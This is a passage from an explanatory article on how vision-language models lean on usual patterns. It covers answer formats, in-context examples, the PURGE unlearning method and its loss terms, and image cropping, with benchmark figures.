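The format of the answer mattered even more than the labels. On 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the correct name and three random ones. Its accuracy fell to 90.7% when the three wrong names were categories that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 names. A chat model may also reply with a name that is not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 27% of the images, and replacing each such answer with the most similar listed name raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. Its accuracy was higher still, 62.0%, when it described the image freely and a program then found the nearest category.

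Other pictures in the same request can also create an expectation. The supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compares requests containing ten images from mixed categories with requests containing ten from the same category. With the original labels, GPT-4o scored 75.8% on the mixed requests and 86.0% on the same-category ones, and Qwen3-VL scored 63.5% and 77.0%. The models often gave all ten images the same label, which helped when the images shared a category.

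### Examples that contradict the usual pattern

If ten similar pictures can create an expectation, examples in the prompt might also weaken one. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, judging an object's orientation, and judging its position relative to another object. The usual answer was right for 650 of the test images and wrong for 510. Before each test image, the model received up to 32 other images with correct answers, balanced as far as possible between usual and unusual cases.

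With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 points on the unusual images and 2.9 on the usual ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the unusual images and lost 1.6 on the usual ones. Models of about that size from four other families also improved. Across all test images, Qwen3.5 27B rose from 44.1% to 74.5% and Gemma-4 31B from 75.2% to 86.6%. Smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained much less, and shuffling the answers in their examples made little difference, which suggests that they barely used the examples' content.

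Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger models could already detect the unusual detail but answered according to what is usual. They argue that if the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen equally on both kinds of image. However, accuracy on the usual images was already close to its maximum and had little room to rise, which weakens this argument. Their other evidence is that the examples shifted the models' internal attention towards the relevant part, such as the legs, and away from cues to the animal's identity.

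The examples also change the probabilities the model should start from. In the invented case of the chicken, if the prompt makes two and three legs equally likely, the same evidence from the picture gives "three" a probability of 99%, even though the model's vision has not improved. This change also leads to more mistakes on ordinary animals whenever the evidence is unclear. In the leg-counting task, accuracy on usual images fell by 6 to 7 points for the two larger models, while accuracy on unusual ones rose by about 30.

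Vo and colleagues had less success in 2025 when they showed o4-mini examples of animals with abnormal legs. The model did not improve, and its responses sometimes expressed doubt that the examples were correct. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Either way, users would need to suspect that a picture is unusual before thinking to add such examples.

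### Unlearning backgrounds and cropping them out

Unlearning changes the model itself, so users need not suspect anything. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method called PURGE, which sorts training images into a set to retain and a set to forget. In one version, the first set contains images where an object appears without its usual surroundings, and the second contains the surroundings without the object. The model answers whether the object is present, and training minimises

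$$-\ln p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{retain image}) + \lambda \ln p(\text{yes} \mid \text{forget image})$$

The first term preserves recognition of the object, and the second lowers the probability of "yes" when only the surroundings are present. This form can damage the model because the logarithm has no lower limit. Reducing the probability from 0.8 to 0.08 changes the second term from −0.22λ to −2.53λ, and reducing it further to 0.0008 changes it to −7.13λ, although the model had already stopped saying "yes". A second form of the loss compares the probability $p$ with its value $p_0$ before unlearning, using a term such as $2\ln(1 + p/p_0)$. For the same three probabilities this term is 1.39, 0.19 and 0.002, so once the answer has changed, lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss.

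The paper reports that PURGE reduced mentions of absent objects in LLaVA-1.6 7B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, and that overall performance stayed the same or improved in most settings. Another version of PURGE makes its forget images by masking out the object, which leaves a hole. A model could learn to answer "no" whenever an image has a hole, so the researchers also tried filling the holes with plausible scenery.

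Cropping an image removes the surroundings but doesn't change the associations the model has learned. Vo and colleagues saw a gain from deleting backgrounds, which suggests that cropping could help, but a model with cropping tools also has to use them. In their 2025 test, o4-mini could zoom and crop by running its own code, and its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%. It used the tools on about 30% of the questions and usually gave the expected answer immediately on the rest.
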